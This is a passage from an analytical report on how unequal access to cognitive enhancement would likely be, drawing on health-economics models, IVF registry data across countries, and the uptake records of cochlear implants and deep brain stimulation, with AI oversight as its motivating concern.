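If γ is ½ and the price is 1, someone with a wage of 2 buys 1 unit of health, and someone with a wage of 4 buys 4 units. If the price halves, they buy 4 and 16 units. The gap grows from 3 units to 12, but the richer person still buys four times as much. A better treatment, which the model represents as a higher γ, raises both the gap and the ratio. If γ rises to 0.6, the ratio goes from 4 to about 5.7.

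Concentration of oversight is a share, so it depends on the ratio rather than the gap. In this simple model, cheaper enhancement would make everyone better at oversight without changing how concentrated it is, while more powerful enhancement would make it more concentrated.

Goldman and Lakdawalla tested the idea on American household surveys from 1982 to 1996. If treatment widens gaps, health should differ more by education among people with treatable illnesses than among healthy people. Among people aged 45 to 54 with no known chronic illness, college graduates were 17 percentage points more likely to report good health than people who had not finished high school. Among those with a chronic illness such as diabetes or asthma, the difference was 44 points. Among Americans over 80 in their last year of life, when medicine can often do little, the gaps were 40 to 50 percent smaller than among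 others of their age. The pattern was much the same when they compared people who were too ill to work with people who could work. That measure is less open to the bias that would arise if better-educated people were diagnosed earlier, when the illness is milder.

The model fits embryo selection imperfectly, because people can't buy it in small amounts. A modest price cut doesn't help a couple who still can't afford one round of IVF. Couples who can afford several rounds don't gain much more than those who can afford one. If each round yields five embryos and the score's accuracy is 0.45, one round adds 5.6 IQ points and four rounds add 8.9. The main divide would be between families who have some selection and families who have none.

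### Technologies that save effort

Goldman and Lakdawalla make an exception for simplifying technology, meaning medical advances that make treatment easier to use. In the fuller version of their model, people produce health from medical care and their own time. Before the typhoid vaccine, avoiding the disease meant boiling water, washing vegetables and keeping the house very clean. Educated people were probably more likely to do all this, and the vaccine made much of it unnecessary.

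Some new diabetes treatments demand more of patients, and others demand less. Home kits for measuring blood sugar work only for patients willing to prick a finger several times a day and adjust their insulin, so they favour the diligent and well informed. Patients with the more common type of diabetes can take a slow-release form of the drug metformin as one pill a day. The economists found a similar contrast between complicated HIV treatment, which widened gaps, and simple blood pressure drugs, which narrowed them. A time-saving treatment narrows a gap only if the time saved outweighs the extra benefit that heavy users get from any improvement in care.

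Cognitive enhancement could replace effort spent on education. Richer parents can spend more on schools and tutors, so an enhancement would narrow the gap between children if it made this spending less important, and widen it if it made the spending more productive. Chin and Muhsin (2025) argue in *Unequal access to reprogenetic cognitive enhancement due to consistently high costs* that the gap is more likely to widen. Chin works for a fertility consultancy in Singapore, where schools group children by test scores. Chin and Muhsin argue that enhanced children would end up in the same classes, and that their parents would buy even more tuition to keep them ahead of one another. They offer no data, but competitive parents already behave this way.

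Embryo selection is also complicated to use. The mother must take hormone injections and visit a clinic repeatedly, and then the couple must choose between embryos using scores few people can interpret. A pill is far simpler, but current pills do little.

### Gaps that open and then close

In 2000 the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, based on studies of child health in Brazil. They claimed that new health interventions reach better-off people first, which widens gaps, and that the gaps narrow later as poorer people gain access. The narrowing depends on the rich eventually reaching "minimum achievable levels for morbidity and mortality", when they have little left to gain and everyone else can catch up (original wording quoted in Nambiar, Rajbhandary and colleagues, 2019, *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East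 Asia Region*).

Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) later tested the hypothesis on births in hospitals and clinics. *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries and compared five wealth groups in each. Where few women gave birth in a health facility, the richest fifth were well ahead of everyone else. The gap was widest where about half of all births took place in a facility. Where more than 60 percent did, usually only the poorest fifth lagged behind.

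Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If a population consists of two equal groups and 10 percent of people use a treatment, the gap in use between the groups cannot exceed 20 percentage points. The limit rises to 100 points at 50 percent use and falls back to 20 at 90 percent. But *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compares mother and child health across countries, concludes that these limits do not fully explain the pattern. The order in which groups take up a treatment also matters.

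The change can be quick. In 2006 the richest 40 percent of Brazilian women were far more likely than the rest to have six or more check-ups during pregnancy. By 2013 only the poorest women were well behind, according to *Measurement of social inequalities in health*.

Chen, Bracke and Delaruelle (2026), in *The line is drawn, the fate is cast*, looked for the same rise and fall across six health checks in China, where household registration divides people into urban and rural. They compared how long after age 16 people first had each check. Urban-registered people waited about 22 percent less than rural-registered people living in cities for an eye test, and 15 percent less for a dental exam. The difference was 8 to 11 percent for blood tests and blood pressure checks, which were already common, and 7 to 11 percent for breast and prostate cancer screening, which was still rare. This pattern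 fits the hypothesis, but it rests on only six checks and on people over 45 remembering when they first had each one.

Evidence about whole countries is weaker. Costa-Font, Hernandez-Quevedo and Sato (2017), in *A Health ‘Kuznets’ Curve’?*, found that health gaps between rich and poor grow with national income until it reaches somewhere between $26,000 and $38,700 per person, and then shrink. But in their worldwide data, national income explained no more than about a fifth of the differences between countries.

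### Does enhancement have a ceiling?

The inverse equity hypothesis is encouraging about the poor catching up in enhancement only if the rich eventually stop gaining. They probably do with today's drugs, since people who already score well seem to gain least. The gain from embryo selection is also limited for a single child, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

The ceiling is less certain over several generations. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that Herasight's in-house philosopher has said repeated selection could produce an intelligence gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. The size of the gap would depend on whom the selected people have children with, because a parent passes on half of the genetic gain on average. Suppose selection adds 7 IQ points each time. If selected people always had children with unselected partners, and selected again, their descendants'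 advantage would be 7 points, then 10.5, and would level off at 14. If they always had children with each other, it would grow by 7 points every generation until the genetic scores used for selection stopped working. Each generation takes about 30 years, so this matters more for inequality in the next century than for the oversight of AI in the next few decades.

Embryo selection and editing also differ from most medicine because people can't receive them later in life. A poor patient who gets a new drug ten years after a rich one can still benefit from it. Suppose rich couples began selecting embryos in 2027 and poor couples did so equally often from 2047. The gap among newborns would close in 20 years, but the last people born before 2047 would not reach 65 until about 2111. Until then, the workforce that supplies AI overseers would include people born while access was unequal.

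An implant for adults would not have this problem, but it might have no upper limit either, if its makers kept improving it and rich people kept replacing theirs.

### Why the same people stay ahead

Poorer people have died younger for at least two centuries, although the main causes of death have changed almost completely. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995), the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan argued that this is because some social conditions are fundamental causes, which affect health by many routes at once, with new routes replacing those that close. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) calls money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections "flexible resources". People who have them can move away from a cholera epidemic or find the best doctor for heart disease.

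On this theory, wealth and education should help most against diseases that medicine can prevent or treat. Phelan and colleagues cite a study of 53 cancers in which survival gaps between white Americans and disadvantaged minorities were larger for the more treatable cancers. They also cite a study by the economists Sherry Glied and Adriana Lleras-Muney, who found larger gaps by education in diseases where death rates had fallen faster or regulators had approved more new drugs. The second study is stronger evidence than any single case because it covers many diseases and found the same result in two datasets.

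Such gaps can close quickly or last for decades. Better-off Americans were more likely to get the polio vaccine at first, but mass distribution soon ended their advantage. In 2010, Phelan and colleagues wrote that richer and better-educated women were still more likely to have the Pap test for cervical cancer, which dates from the 1940s. They recommend measures that reach people whatever their resources, such as adding folic acid to grain instead of telling pregnant women to take a supplement. No enhancement now available could be delivered that way. The nearest equivalent is iodised salt, which protects children's mental development where diets lack iodine, but that is not enhancement because it corrects a deficiency.

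The theory has an acknowledged weakness. When rich people do something unhealthy, a defender can always say that they wanted something else more, such as success at work, and the theory is hard to refute if such explanations come only after the fact. For enhancement, this exception probably disappears, because people would use enhancement to get ahead at work. The income gradient could therefore be steeper than for health care, unless many well-off people object to enhancement on principle.

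Most research follows one technology at a time. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health* (Weiss, Rydland and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies and pointed out that this hides advantages that build up over a series of technologies. If the people who selected embryos in the 2020s were also the first to buy useful implants in the 2040s, each gap might look modest while the total became large. The review also found that gaps opened even where doctors decided who got a treatment, so medical supervision alone would not make access to enhancement equal.

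### Will embryo selection stay expensive?

All of these theories allow gaps to narrow if treatment becomes cheap enough, but Chin and Muhsin doubt that embryo selection or editing ever will. They accept that mass production made mobile phones and computers, once luxuries, affordable, and they expect the chemicals used in embryo work to get cheaper too. They argue, though, that embryo work also needs skilled doctors and laboratory staff for each patient, and their pay rises with the cost of living. They give the example of dental implants, which are still expensive after decades on the market because a trained surgeon has to fit them.

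If a round of IVF costs $20,000 and genetic testing of the embryos costs $25,000, a 90 percent fall in the price of testing would only halve the total. Couples who are already having IVF because they are infertile would save most of the added cost of selecting an embryo, but other couples would still have to pay for IVF.

The word "always" in Chin and Muhsin's argument is harder to defend. They give no price history, even for dental implants. Skilled work can also become cheaper through better organisation, as it did when the Aravind eye hospitals in India arranged cataract surgery like an assembly line. Machines may replace some of the labour too. In July 2026 the fertility company IVI RMA (2026) announced a partnership to open the first automated IVF laboratory in the United States. A doctor still has to collect the eggs, however, and patients will pay less only if competition forces clinics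 to pass on the saving. AI could automate more of the work, but the faster AI improves, the less useful a child who needs 25 years to grow up will be for overseeing it.

Patents raise prices for only about 20 years, so any new enhancing drug should become cheaper when its patent expires. Herasight instead keeps its method for polygenic scores secret, which it can do indefinitely, but competitors with access to enough genetic data can build their own scores.

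Labour costs also matter less to patients when somebody else pays. Heart surgery needs a lot of skilled labour. In Australia, where public insurance covers hospital treatment, better-off heart attack patients got bypass operations first, but the gap later disappeared, according to a study described by Weiss and colleagues.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether governments would pay for embryo selection. Chin and Muhsin say they won't, because it is costly and nobody needs it to stay alive or healthy. In the United States, Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not even cover the IVF that embryo selection requires, according to Live Science (2026). An article from The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, argues that unequal access is not inevitable and that European countries could include embryo screening in their public health systems. But the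 article is more about health than intelligence, and several of those countries would first have to lift their bans.

Governments might still want a cleverer population, which would earn more and pay more tax. Suppose selection adds 7 IQ points, each point raises earnings by 1 percent, and the child earns $50,000 a year from age 22 to 62 and pays 30 percent of it in tax. The extra tax is $1,050 a year, worth about $13,000 when discounted to the year of birth at 3 percent. That would not cover a round of IVF, but it would cover the $6,000 that Nucleus charged for testing, if its scores are as good as it claims. On these figures, a subsidy could pay for itself only for couples already having IVF. The calculation leaves out benefits that cleverer people might bring to others, including better oversight of AI, so a government could reasonably decide to pay more.

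Subsidies would probably increase use a great deal, but would not necessarily make it more equal. Halving what patients pay for fertility treatment could more than double the resulting births, according to *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026), a press release from ESHRE, the European society of fertility specialists. But *Understanding Health Disparities Across Education Groups*, an early version of Goldman and Lakdawalla's work, warns that even universal health insurance may widen health gaps, because it lowers the price for those who already use the most care. Offering every couple the same number of free rounds of treatment would avoid much of this problem, but a partial discount would not.

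Records of earlier technologies can test these predictions:

- Income gaps should be smaller, and close sooner, for simple pills than for treatments that demand time and effort from patients.
- In countries where IVF is rare, the richest should be far ahead of everyone else. Where it is common, only the poorest should lag behind.
- As one drug or device becomes common, better-off patients should already be moving to a newer one.
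- Drug prices should drop sharply after patents expire, while the prices of IVF and surgery should roughly follow wages, however many people have them.
- Income gaps in IVF and surgery should be narrower where the state pays the full cost.

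## Fertility registries: who gets IVF, within and between countries

Embryo selection and embryo editing both require IVF, so neither can reach more families than IVF does. IVF also gives the best evidence of how such techniques might spread. Clinics have offered it since 1978, and national registries, which collect clinics' records, show who has had it and with what result.

IVF is still rare after nearly fifty years. According to *Infertility services in the context of decreasing total fertility rates* (Mburu, Kiarie and Allotey, 2025), at least 10 million children have been born through IVF, and about 800,000 more are born each year. ESHRE's *ART fact sheet* puts the yearly number at about a million, allowing for clinics that do not report to registries. Either figure is less than 1 percent of the world's births. Roughly one in 800 people alive today was conceived by IVF.

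This limits how much embryo selection could do for now. Suppose all of those million children came from the highest-scoring of ten embryos and gained 7 IQ points, about the most that today's genetic scores offer. Around 5,700 of them would have IQs above 145, instead of 1,350. But if the standard IQ curve applied everywhere, about 180,000 of the 130 million children born each year would score that high anyway. Using embryo selection for every IVF birth in the world would raise that number by 2 to 3 percent.

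### Cost and use in 22 countries and regions

*Cost-to-baby as a percentage of median household income predicts population-level access* (Silvestri, Rooks and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete comparison between countries. It covers 22 countries and regions that together perform more than 95 percent of the world's IVF.

Silvestri and colleagues calculated the cost of having one baby through IVF. Clinics charge by the cycle, or round of treatment, and most cycles fail. In the United States a cycle costs about $30,000 and clinics perform 2.8 cycles for each birth, so a baby costs about $85,000. They divided both this cost and the net cost, which is what patients pay after insurance, subsidies and tax relief, by the median household income after tax.

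| Country or region | Full cost of one birth (% of median household income) | Cost to patients (% of median household income) | IVF births per 1,000 women aged 15–49 | IVF share of all births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 66 | 13 | 7.00 | 8.7% |
| Spain | 75 | 52 | 3.76 | 11.7% |
| Taiwan | 136 | 73 | 3.10 | 11.9% |
| Japan | 71 | 27 | 3.05 | 9.3% |
| South Korea | 119 | 28 | 2.45 | 11.8% |
| Western Europe, without Spain and the UK | 83 | 38 | 1.82 | 3.9% |
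| United Kingdom | 136 | 99 | 1.37 | 3.1% |
| China | 142 | 103 | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| United States | 123 | 79 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Brazil | 258 | 236 | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| India | 295 | 292 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| Africa, without Egypt, Tunisia and South Africa | 833 | 825 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

Women in Israel have IVF babies at seven times the American rate and 350 times the rate in most of Africa. IVF accounts for a smaller share of births in Israel than in Taiwan or South Korea only because Israelis have many more children without it. The United States has the highest median income in the comparison, but its IVF rate is well below those of countries where treatment costs patients a smaller share of their income.

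The totals look different because China is so large. On these figures, China has about a third of all IVF babies, about four times as many as the United States. Africa has about a third of the world's births but little more than 1 percent of its IVF births. In 2016 the clinics that reported from Mali collected eggs 126 times, according to Kupka, Chambers and colleagues, in *International Committee for Monitoring Assisted Reproductive Technology world report*. Fewer than a quarter of African clinics sent in figures, so Africa's true total may be higher, but not by enough to change the comparison.

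### The power law

Silvestri and colleagues fitted a power law to the relation between cost and use. In a power law, each halving of one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor. Each halving of what patients pay goes with 2.67 times as many IVF births, and since 2.67 is about 2 to the power 1.42, the relation is:

births per 1,000 women = k × (net cost as a share of income)^(−1.42)

where k is a constant. In India patients pay 292 percent of a year's household income for one IVF baby. If that fell to 50 percent, the cost would be 5.84 times lower, and births would rise by a factor of 5.84^1.42, or about 12. India would go from 0.14 IVF births per 1,000 women to about 1.7, close to Western Europe's rate today.

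If India matched Western European rates of IVF, about 650,000 IVF babies would be born there each year, compared with 54,000 now. At their present success rate, clinics would have to perform about 2.7 million cycles a year, more than twice as many as China does. If the state paid the difference between the full cost and what patients paid, it would spend about $10 billion a year, close to the central government's whole health budget. So even Western European rates, which leave 96 percent of births outside IVF, are far out of India's reach unless treatment becomes much cheaper.

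The power law fits the data well, with net cost accounting for 84 percent of the variation in IVF births per woman on a logarithmic scale. That doesn't prove that cutting the price would have the predicted effect. Countries where IVF is cheap relative to income are mostly rich, and rich countries also have more clinics and more women who wait until their thirties to have children. High use may itself bring prices down. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figures are not forecasts of what a policy would do.

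The study's cost data are much less reliable than its registry counts of births. For some countries, the estimates of what patients pay came partly from asking AI chatbots to find and combine sources. The study tested its result by varying each cost by 5 to 10 percent, which seems a narrow margin for such estimates. Seven of the eight authors have also worked for, advised or taken fees from Conceivable Life Sciences, a company that automates IVF laboratories and supported the study. The company stands to benefit from a finding that cheaper IVF would greatly increase demand. Still, the gap between Israel and India would be very large on any estimate of price.

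Affordability does not fully explain how much countries use IVF. Taiwanese patients pay nearly as large a share of their income for it as Americans do, yet Taiwan has more than three times as many IVF births per woman. France refunds almost the whole cost but is not among the countries with the highest use, which Silvestri and colleagues attribute to underfunded laboratories and too few places for patients. *Cultural determinants influence assisted reproduction usage in Europe* (Präg and Mills, 2017) compared more than 30 European countries and found that public acceptance of IVF was a major reason for differences in use, beyond national wealth and religion. Acceptance could matter still more for choosing embryos by predicted IQ, which several rich countries forbid.

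### Who has IVF in rich countries

Use of fertility treatment varies widely between groups within a country. *Maternal education and its association with maternal and neonatal adverse outcomes* covers 190,444 American women who had a single baby between 2016 and 2020 after fertility drugs, insemination or IVF. Three quarters of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of all American women giving birth. Births after these treatments were therefore around six times as common among graduates as among other mothers. Lazzari and Tierney (2023) found, in *Parental sociodemographics of medically assisted reproduction births in the United States*, that the fathers of children conceived with medical help were also older, better educated and more often white than other fathers.

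The gap in England is smaller but still wide. In *Exploring Socio-Economic Characteristics Associated With Having a Live Birth*, Brown and Guthmuller (2026) used a household survey from 2009 to 2022 to compare 316 women who had a baby by IVF with 10,219 who conceived without medical help. Of the IVF mothers, 67 percent had a degree, compared with 46 percent of the others, and 79 percent owned their home or had a mortgage, compared with 57 percent. By these figures, IVF births were about 2.4 times as common among graduates as among mothers without a degree, and nearly three times as common among home owners as among tenants.

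Some of this reflects need, because graduates tend to have children later and older women are more likely to need IVF. *Educational gradients in the prevalence of medically assisted reproduction births* (2025) compares 3.9 million births in Denmark, France, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all five countries, university-educated mothers were more likely to have had medical help conceiving. Once the comparison accounted for the mother's age and whether she had a partner, the difference disappeared in the United Kingdom and mostly disappeared in Spain. It shrank but persisted in Denmark and France, and seemed to be largest in the United States, where patients get the least public funding.

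After also controlling for age, region, employment and many other factors, Brown and Guthmuller found that women in social housing were 3 percentage points less likely than home owners to have conceived by IVF. That is a large difference, because only 3 percent of the women in the survey had used IVF. The effect of having a degree was weaker and could have been due to chance. In England, money and housing seem to matter more than education itself.

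### Free treatment in Denmark

If cost were the only barrier to IVF, richer and poorer people would use it at the same rate wherever it is free. Denmark is a good place to test this. For three decades the state offered childless couples three cycles of IVF in which doctors collect fresh eggs. Patients paid only for drugs, up to a yearly limit that is now about €640. Two Danish surveys found no difference in infertility between social classes or levels of education, so need should be about equal.

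*Medically assisted reproduction cannot fully counteract the social- and age-related challenges* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a national study of IVF in public clinics. Among women aged 35 to 40, the odds of having IVF were 5.26 times as high in the richest fifth as in the poorest. Because few people have IVF, this means the richest were roughly five times as likely to have it. In private clinics, where patients pay the full cost, the odds ratio was lower, at 3.12.

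*Social Gradients in Medically Assisted Reproduction* reaches the opposite conclusion about clinics. In its data, which cover all Danish births and treatments from 2006 to 2023, the gaps in who started treatment were much larger at private clinics than at public ones. The first study compared income groups, while this one mainly compared levels of education and adjusted for whether a woman had a partner and for how long. Women without a partner are more likely to have a low household income and less likely to be trying for a baby, which may have inflated the gap in the first study. Both studies found a clear gap where treatment was free.

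The gap continues after treatment starts. Uggerhøj, Skaaning and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic disparities in achieving a live birth after initiating ART treatment*, followed 68,738 Danish women who began IVF between 1994 and 2017. By the end, 71 percent of the richest fifth and 65 percent of the poorest fifth had given birth. These figures understate the gap because the richest women had started treatment about two years older, when success is less likely. Among women of the same age, the richest gave birth at twice the rate of the poorest.

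The main reason seems to be that poorer women stopped sooner. After a failed first cycle, the richest fifth went on to a second at 2.2 times the rate of the poorest fifth, and the ratio was about the same for a third. It rose to 2.9 for the fourth cycle, by which point most women had used up their free treatment, and to 3.5 for the fifth. If the later ratios show what happens when patients pay, free treatment removed between a third and a half of the richest women's lead. This estimate is rough because women who reach a fifth cycle are unusually determined. Uggerhøj and colleagues suggest that inflexible working hours and long journeys to clinics explain some of the remaining gap.

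Stopping IVF early would matter even more for embryo selection than for having a baby, because fewer cycles mean fewer embryos. Couples able to go through three cycles would have more embryos to choose from than couples who gave up after one, even if the state paid for every cycle and genetic test.

In Italy, Cozzani's *Socioeconomic differences in ART treatment success* found that differences in IVF births between social groups did not seem to come from differences in treatment success, at least in heavily subsidised public clinics. The Danish gap in success, by contrast, was similar in public and private clinics and did not narrow between 2006 and 2023.

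In Norway, where the state also subsidises treatment, the educational gap in how much IVF adds to the number of births has persisted and may have grown, according to N-IUSSP's *The growing role of ART in fertility rates in Norway*. Use among less advantaged Norwegians has been rising, according to Goisis and Kravdal (2026) in *Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Offspring's School Grades by Maternal Education*, but use among graduates has risen too. They also point out that IVF children often get better school grades than other children, largely because their parents are better off. Embryo selection would add to an advantage that many of these children already have.

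These records only partly fit the inverse equity hypothesis, which predicts that just the poorest lag behind once a treatment is common. In Denmark, where IVF accounted for 9.5 percent of births in 2022, the birth rate after treatment still rose with each step up in income. One explanation is that IVF demands effort, which favours people with time and flexible jobs at every income level.

### What public money changed

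American states provide the clearest comparison between places that make insurers pay for IVF and places that don't. *Impact of in vitro fertilization state mandates for third party insurance coverage* (Peipert, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13 states required private insurers to cover IVF by 2022. In 2018, clinics in the six states with the most generous rules performed 6.2 cycles for every 1,000 women aged 25 to 44, compared with 2.7 in the other states. Differences in women's ages did not explain the gap.

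The six states include Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which are rich and well educated, so their residents would probably have used more IVF even without mandates. But use also grew faster in New Jersey after its 2001 mandate, and in Connecticut after its 2005 mandate, than in states without one, which is better evidence that insurance made a difference. The six states also had about 30 percent more clinics per woman than the rest of the country, and each clinic performed about 80 percent more cycles.

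Mandates increased the number of patients more than they changed who the patients were. A 2005 survey of people using fertility services in Massachusetts, which had a mandate, found that 60 percent had household incomes above $100,000, compared with 18 percent of the state's households. Nearly half had an advanced degree, compared with 12 percent of the population, and none had left school without a diploma. The state's population includes students and pensioners, which exaggerates the gaps somewhat, but age can hardly explain differences that large. Similarly, research on race found that mandates were associated with greater use among all racial groups, but use remained lower among Black and Hispanic women.

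The design of the laws explains part of this. They apply only to private insurance, and employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly are exempt. Some states also exempt small firms and employers with religious objections. Medicaid covered fertility treatment only in New York. Insurance mandates therefore help people with good jobs the most.

In England, by contrast, the share of IVF cycles funded by the National Health Service (NHS) fell from 40 percent in 2012 to 24 percent in 2022. National guidance recommends three free cycles for women who have been trying to conceive for two years, but regional health boards decide what to pay for. Brown and Guthmuller conclude that the cuts widened inequality, but their results only weakly support this. In Yorkshire and the Humber, where the cuts were among the deepest, women became 3 percentage points less likely to have had a baby by IVF.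 The gaps by education, housing and employment did not change detectably after 2018, but the survey included so few IVF mothers that even a substantial change could have gone unnoticed.

Japan's national health insurance began covering IVF in April 2022. Patients pay 30 percent of the price if the woman is under 43 when treatment begins. Japanese clinics registered about 450,000 cycles in 2020, 498,000 in 2021 and 544,000 in 2022, so treatment grew by 11 percent in the year before coverage began and by 9 percent in the year it began.

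The power law predicts a much larger rise in births. Japanese patients now pay 27 percent of a year's income for a baby, while the full cost is 71 percent. If they had paid the full cost before, births should have risen almost fourfold. But earlier subsidies already covered part of the bill, and clinics cannot double their staff in a few months. Even so, the Japanese figures suggest that the differences between countries took decades to develop, and that a country that cuts the price will not quickly catch up with those where IVF has long been cheap.

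Israel has gone furthest in funding IVF. The state pays until a woman has two children with her current partner, and Israeli women have nearly 12 times as many cycles as American women. An Israeli study found no link between social position and the chance of becoming pregnant after treatment, but it interviewed only a small number of patients, and Uggerhøj and colleagues think it had a high risk of bias. Israeli culture also encourages having children unusually strongly, so other governments that funded IVF as generously might not get the same result.

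Public funding has done more to increase the total number of patients than to equalise access. In the best-documented cases, treatment at least doubled under public funding, and gaps between social groups narrowed. Public funding has done almost nothing about the largest gap, between countries. The richest Danes were about five times as likely as the poorest to have free IVF, but an average Danish woman is far more likely to have it than an average woman in India, however much the Indian woman needs it. Governments that can't afford basic hospital care are unlikely to pay for IVF.

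### From IVF to choosing embryos

Only some IVF patients have their embryos tested and so could select among them. Kupka and colleagues counted about 83,000 cycles with genetic testing of embryos in 2016, out of 2.8 million reported cycles. The United States accounted for 45 percent of the tested cycles. Neither China nor any African country reported a figure. Most of these tests look for missing or extra chromosomes, or for a disease that runs in the family, not for IQ.

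Genetic testing of embryos has since become common in the United States. Peipert and colleagues report that it was part of 38 percent of IVF cycles there in 2018. Selecting embryos by predicted intelligence is legal in the country, so many of these patients could do it by buying one more service.

Insurance for IVF does not seem to increase embryo testing. Between 2014 and 2016, clinics tested embryos in 20 percent of cycles in American states with an insurance mandate and 28 percent in states without one. Testing for single-gene diseases was equally common in both. The difference came from chromosome tests and sex selection, which insurers seldom cover. One explanation is that people who can pay for IVF themselves can also pay for extras. Another is that patients paying for each cycle want to get the most from it. Either way, patients who pay privately are the most likely to choose embryos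 for reasons that insurers don't recognise as medical.

Public money for IVF goes to people who have trouble conceiving or who have no partner of the opposite sex. A fertile couple who wanted IVF only to choose an embryo would normally have to pay the full price, so the first column of costs in the table is the better guide for them, and the advantage of living in a country with generous funding mostly disappears. In Israel, an IVF baby costs 13 percent of a year's income with public funding and 66 percent without it. A fertile couple would pay less than the unfunded figure because they would need fewer cycles than the average patient.

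The reach of embryo selection depends more on how many fertile couples would pay for IVF to choose an embryo than on any improvement in care for the infertile. Even in Taiwan, which has the highest share of IVF births in the table, 88 percent of babies are conceived without IVF.

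## Surgical records: who has received ear and brain implants

Just as embryo selection is available only to people who have IVF, an implant that improved thinking would be available only to people who could get the surgery. Brain-computer interfaces are too new to have much of a record, but there are long records for cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound, and for deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and a few other brain disorders. Both connect electronics to the nervous system, so they are the best available guide to who would get a brain implant for enhancement.

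### Cochlear implants

In a healthy ear, sound moves fluid in the cochlea, a coiled chamber of the inner ear, and hair cells there turn the movement into nerve signals. Most severe deafness comes from damage to these cells. A hearing aid only makes sound louder, which helps little when few hair cells are left. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly, through a thin string of electrodes inside the cochlea. A processor worn behind the ear picks up sound and transmits it to a receiver under the skin, which sends signals to the electrodes.

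American regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) reports about 736,000 registered devices by the end of 2019. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* reports that the number of recipients had reached a million by 2022.

| Country | People with profound or complete hearing loss | Implants by end of 2019 | Implants per 100 such people |
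|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 95,000 | 24,300 | 25 |
| Netherlands | 39,000 | 8,200 | 21 |
| Switzerland | 20,000 | 3,900 | 20 |
| United States | 1.8 million | 183,000 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 303,000 | 18,000 | 6 |
| Brazil | 547,000 | 11,000 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 781,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| South Africa | 278,000 | 2,900 | 1.0 |
| World | 30 million | 736,000 | 2.5 |

These figures from D'Haese and colleagues are rough. Some of the counts came from internet searches, and published estimates for Sweden range from 1 to 13 percent. The table counts devices, not people, and about 30 percent of devices belong to people who have two, so the share of deaf people with an implant is perhaps 15 percent lower than it appears. The lead author works for MED-EL, an implant maker that would benefit if governments decided that too few people had implants. These problems could not explain the 25-fold gap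 between Australia and South Africa.

National wealth explains only part of the pattern. Japan is rich and has universal public health insurance, yet its rate is below Brazil's. A 2016 comparison of six developed countries found that fewer than 10 percent of eligible adults had an implant, whether insurers or the government paid.

Eligible children are much more likely than eligible adults to have cochlear implants. Sorkin (2013), in *Access to cochlear implantation*, reported that 93 percent of eligible children in Flanders had one, compared with about half in the United States. Many rich countries test newborns' hearing, so clinics find deaf babies without waiting for anyone to ask. Few countries screen adults, and *Biohybrid cochlear implants* gives estimates of 2 to 13 percent for the share of eligible American adults who have an implant. The people who might receive a brain interface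 to oversee AI would also be adults, and no screening programme would find them.

In the United States, a cochlear implant costs $40,000 to $60,000 without insurance, and patients then need speech therapy and check-ups for years. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* describes families who travel to India because the device and surgery cost less there.

### A national tender in China

The Chinese government cut the price of cochlear implants quickly. An implant used to cost more than 200,000 yuan, about $28,000. In December 2024 the national health insurer ran a bulk purchase of 11,000 sets, and the average price from the five winning suppliers fell to about 50,000 yuan, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The official price list, which the Shantou city government published, shows that different versions were still available after the tender. One supplier charged 31,536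 yuan for an implant unsuitable for MRI scanners and 30 percent more for one that works with powerful scanners.

Zhoushan Evening News (2026) described a two-year-old who was born deaf. The family had heard that an implant would cost 200,000 yuan, more than a year of their income. After the tender, the total bill was about 69,000 yuan, and insurance and a disability organisation covered all but 25,000 yuan of it.

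It is less clear how much the price cut has increased the number of people with implants. A surgeon in Qingdao told Xu and Luan (2025), of the Qingdao Morning Post, that under 2 percent of older deaf patients had chosen implants at the old price. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Clinical Characteristics of Cochlear Implant Recipients* that one Beijing hospital performed 114 implant operations in the first month of the new prices. But some patients had been waiting for the cut. One man told the news site Huanqiu that he had his right ear done in 2023, then waited two years for prices to fall before having the left one done. Operations like his raise the first months' totals without increasing the number of people with an implant.

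The tender also worked because several companies made similar devices and had to compete. A government buying the first implant that improved reasoning would probably face a single seller and have much less power over the price.

### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is closer to a brain-computer interface because it needs the same surgeons. They place thin electrodes in deep brain areas that control movement and run wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. The stimulator's steady electrical pulses reduce tremor and stiffness.

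American regulators first approved deep brain stimulation (DBS) in 1997, for tremor. Lozano and colleagues (2019) put the worldwide total at more than 160,000 patients. Even among Parkinson's patients who are suitable for it, fewer than 2 percent have the operation, according to Zhang, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2020), in *An International Survey of Deep Brain Stimulation Utilization in Asia and Oceania*.

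In China, surgeons had treated about 312 patients by 2003, five years after the first, and about 1,700 by 2009. Chinese companies then began selling cheaper devices, and by 2020 the total had passed 15,000. Competition probably caused much of this growth, though average incomes also more than doubled in that decade. The device still cost 250,000 to 350,000 yuan. *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* puts the usual insurance payment for a Chinese implantation at 80,000 to 120,000 yuan, less than half of that price. Unless devices have become much cheaper since 2020, patients or hospitals must cover the rest. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays $35,000 to $45,000.

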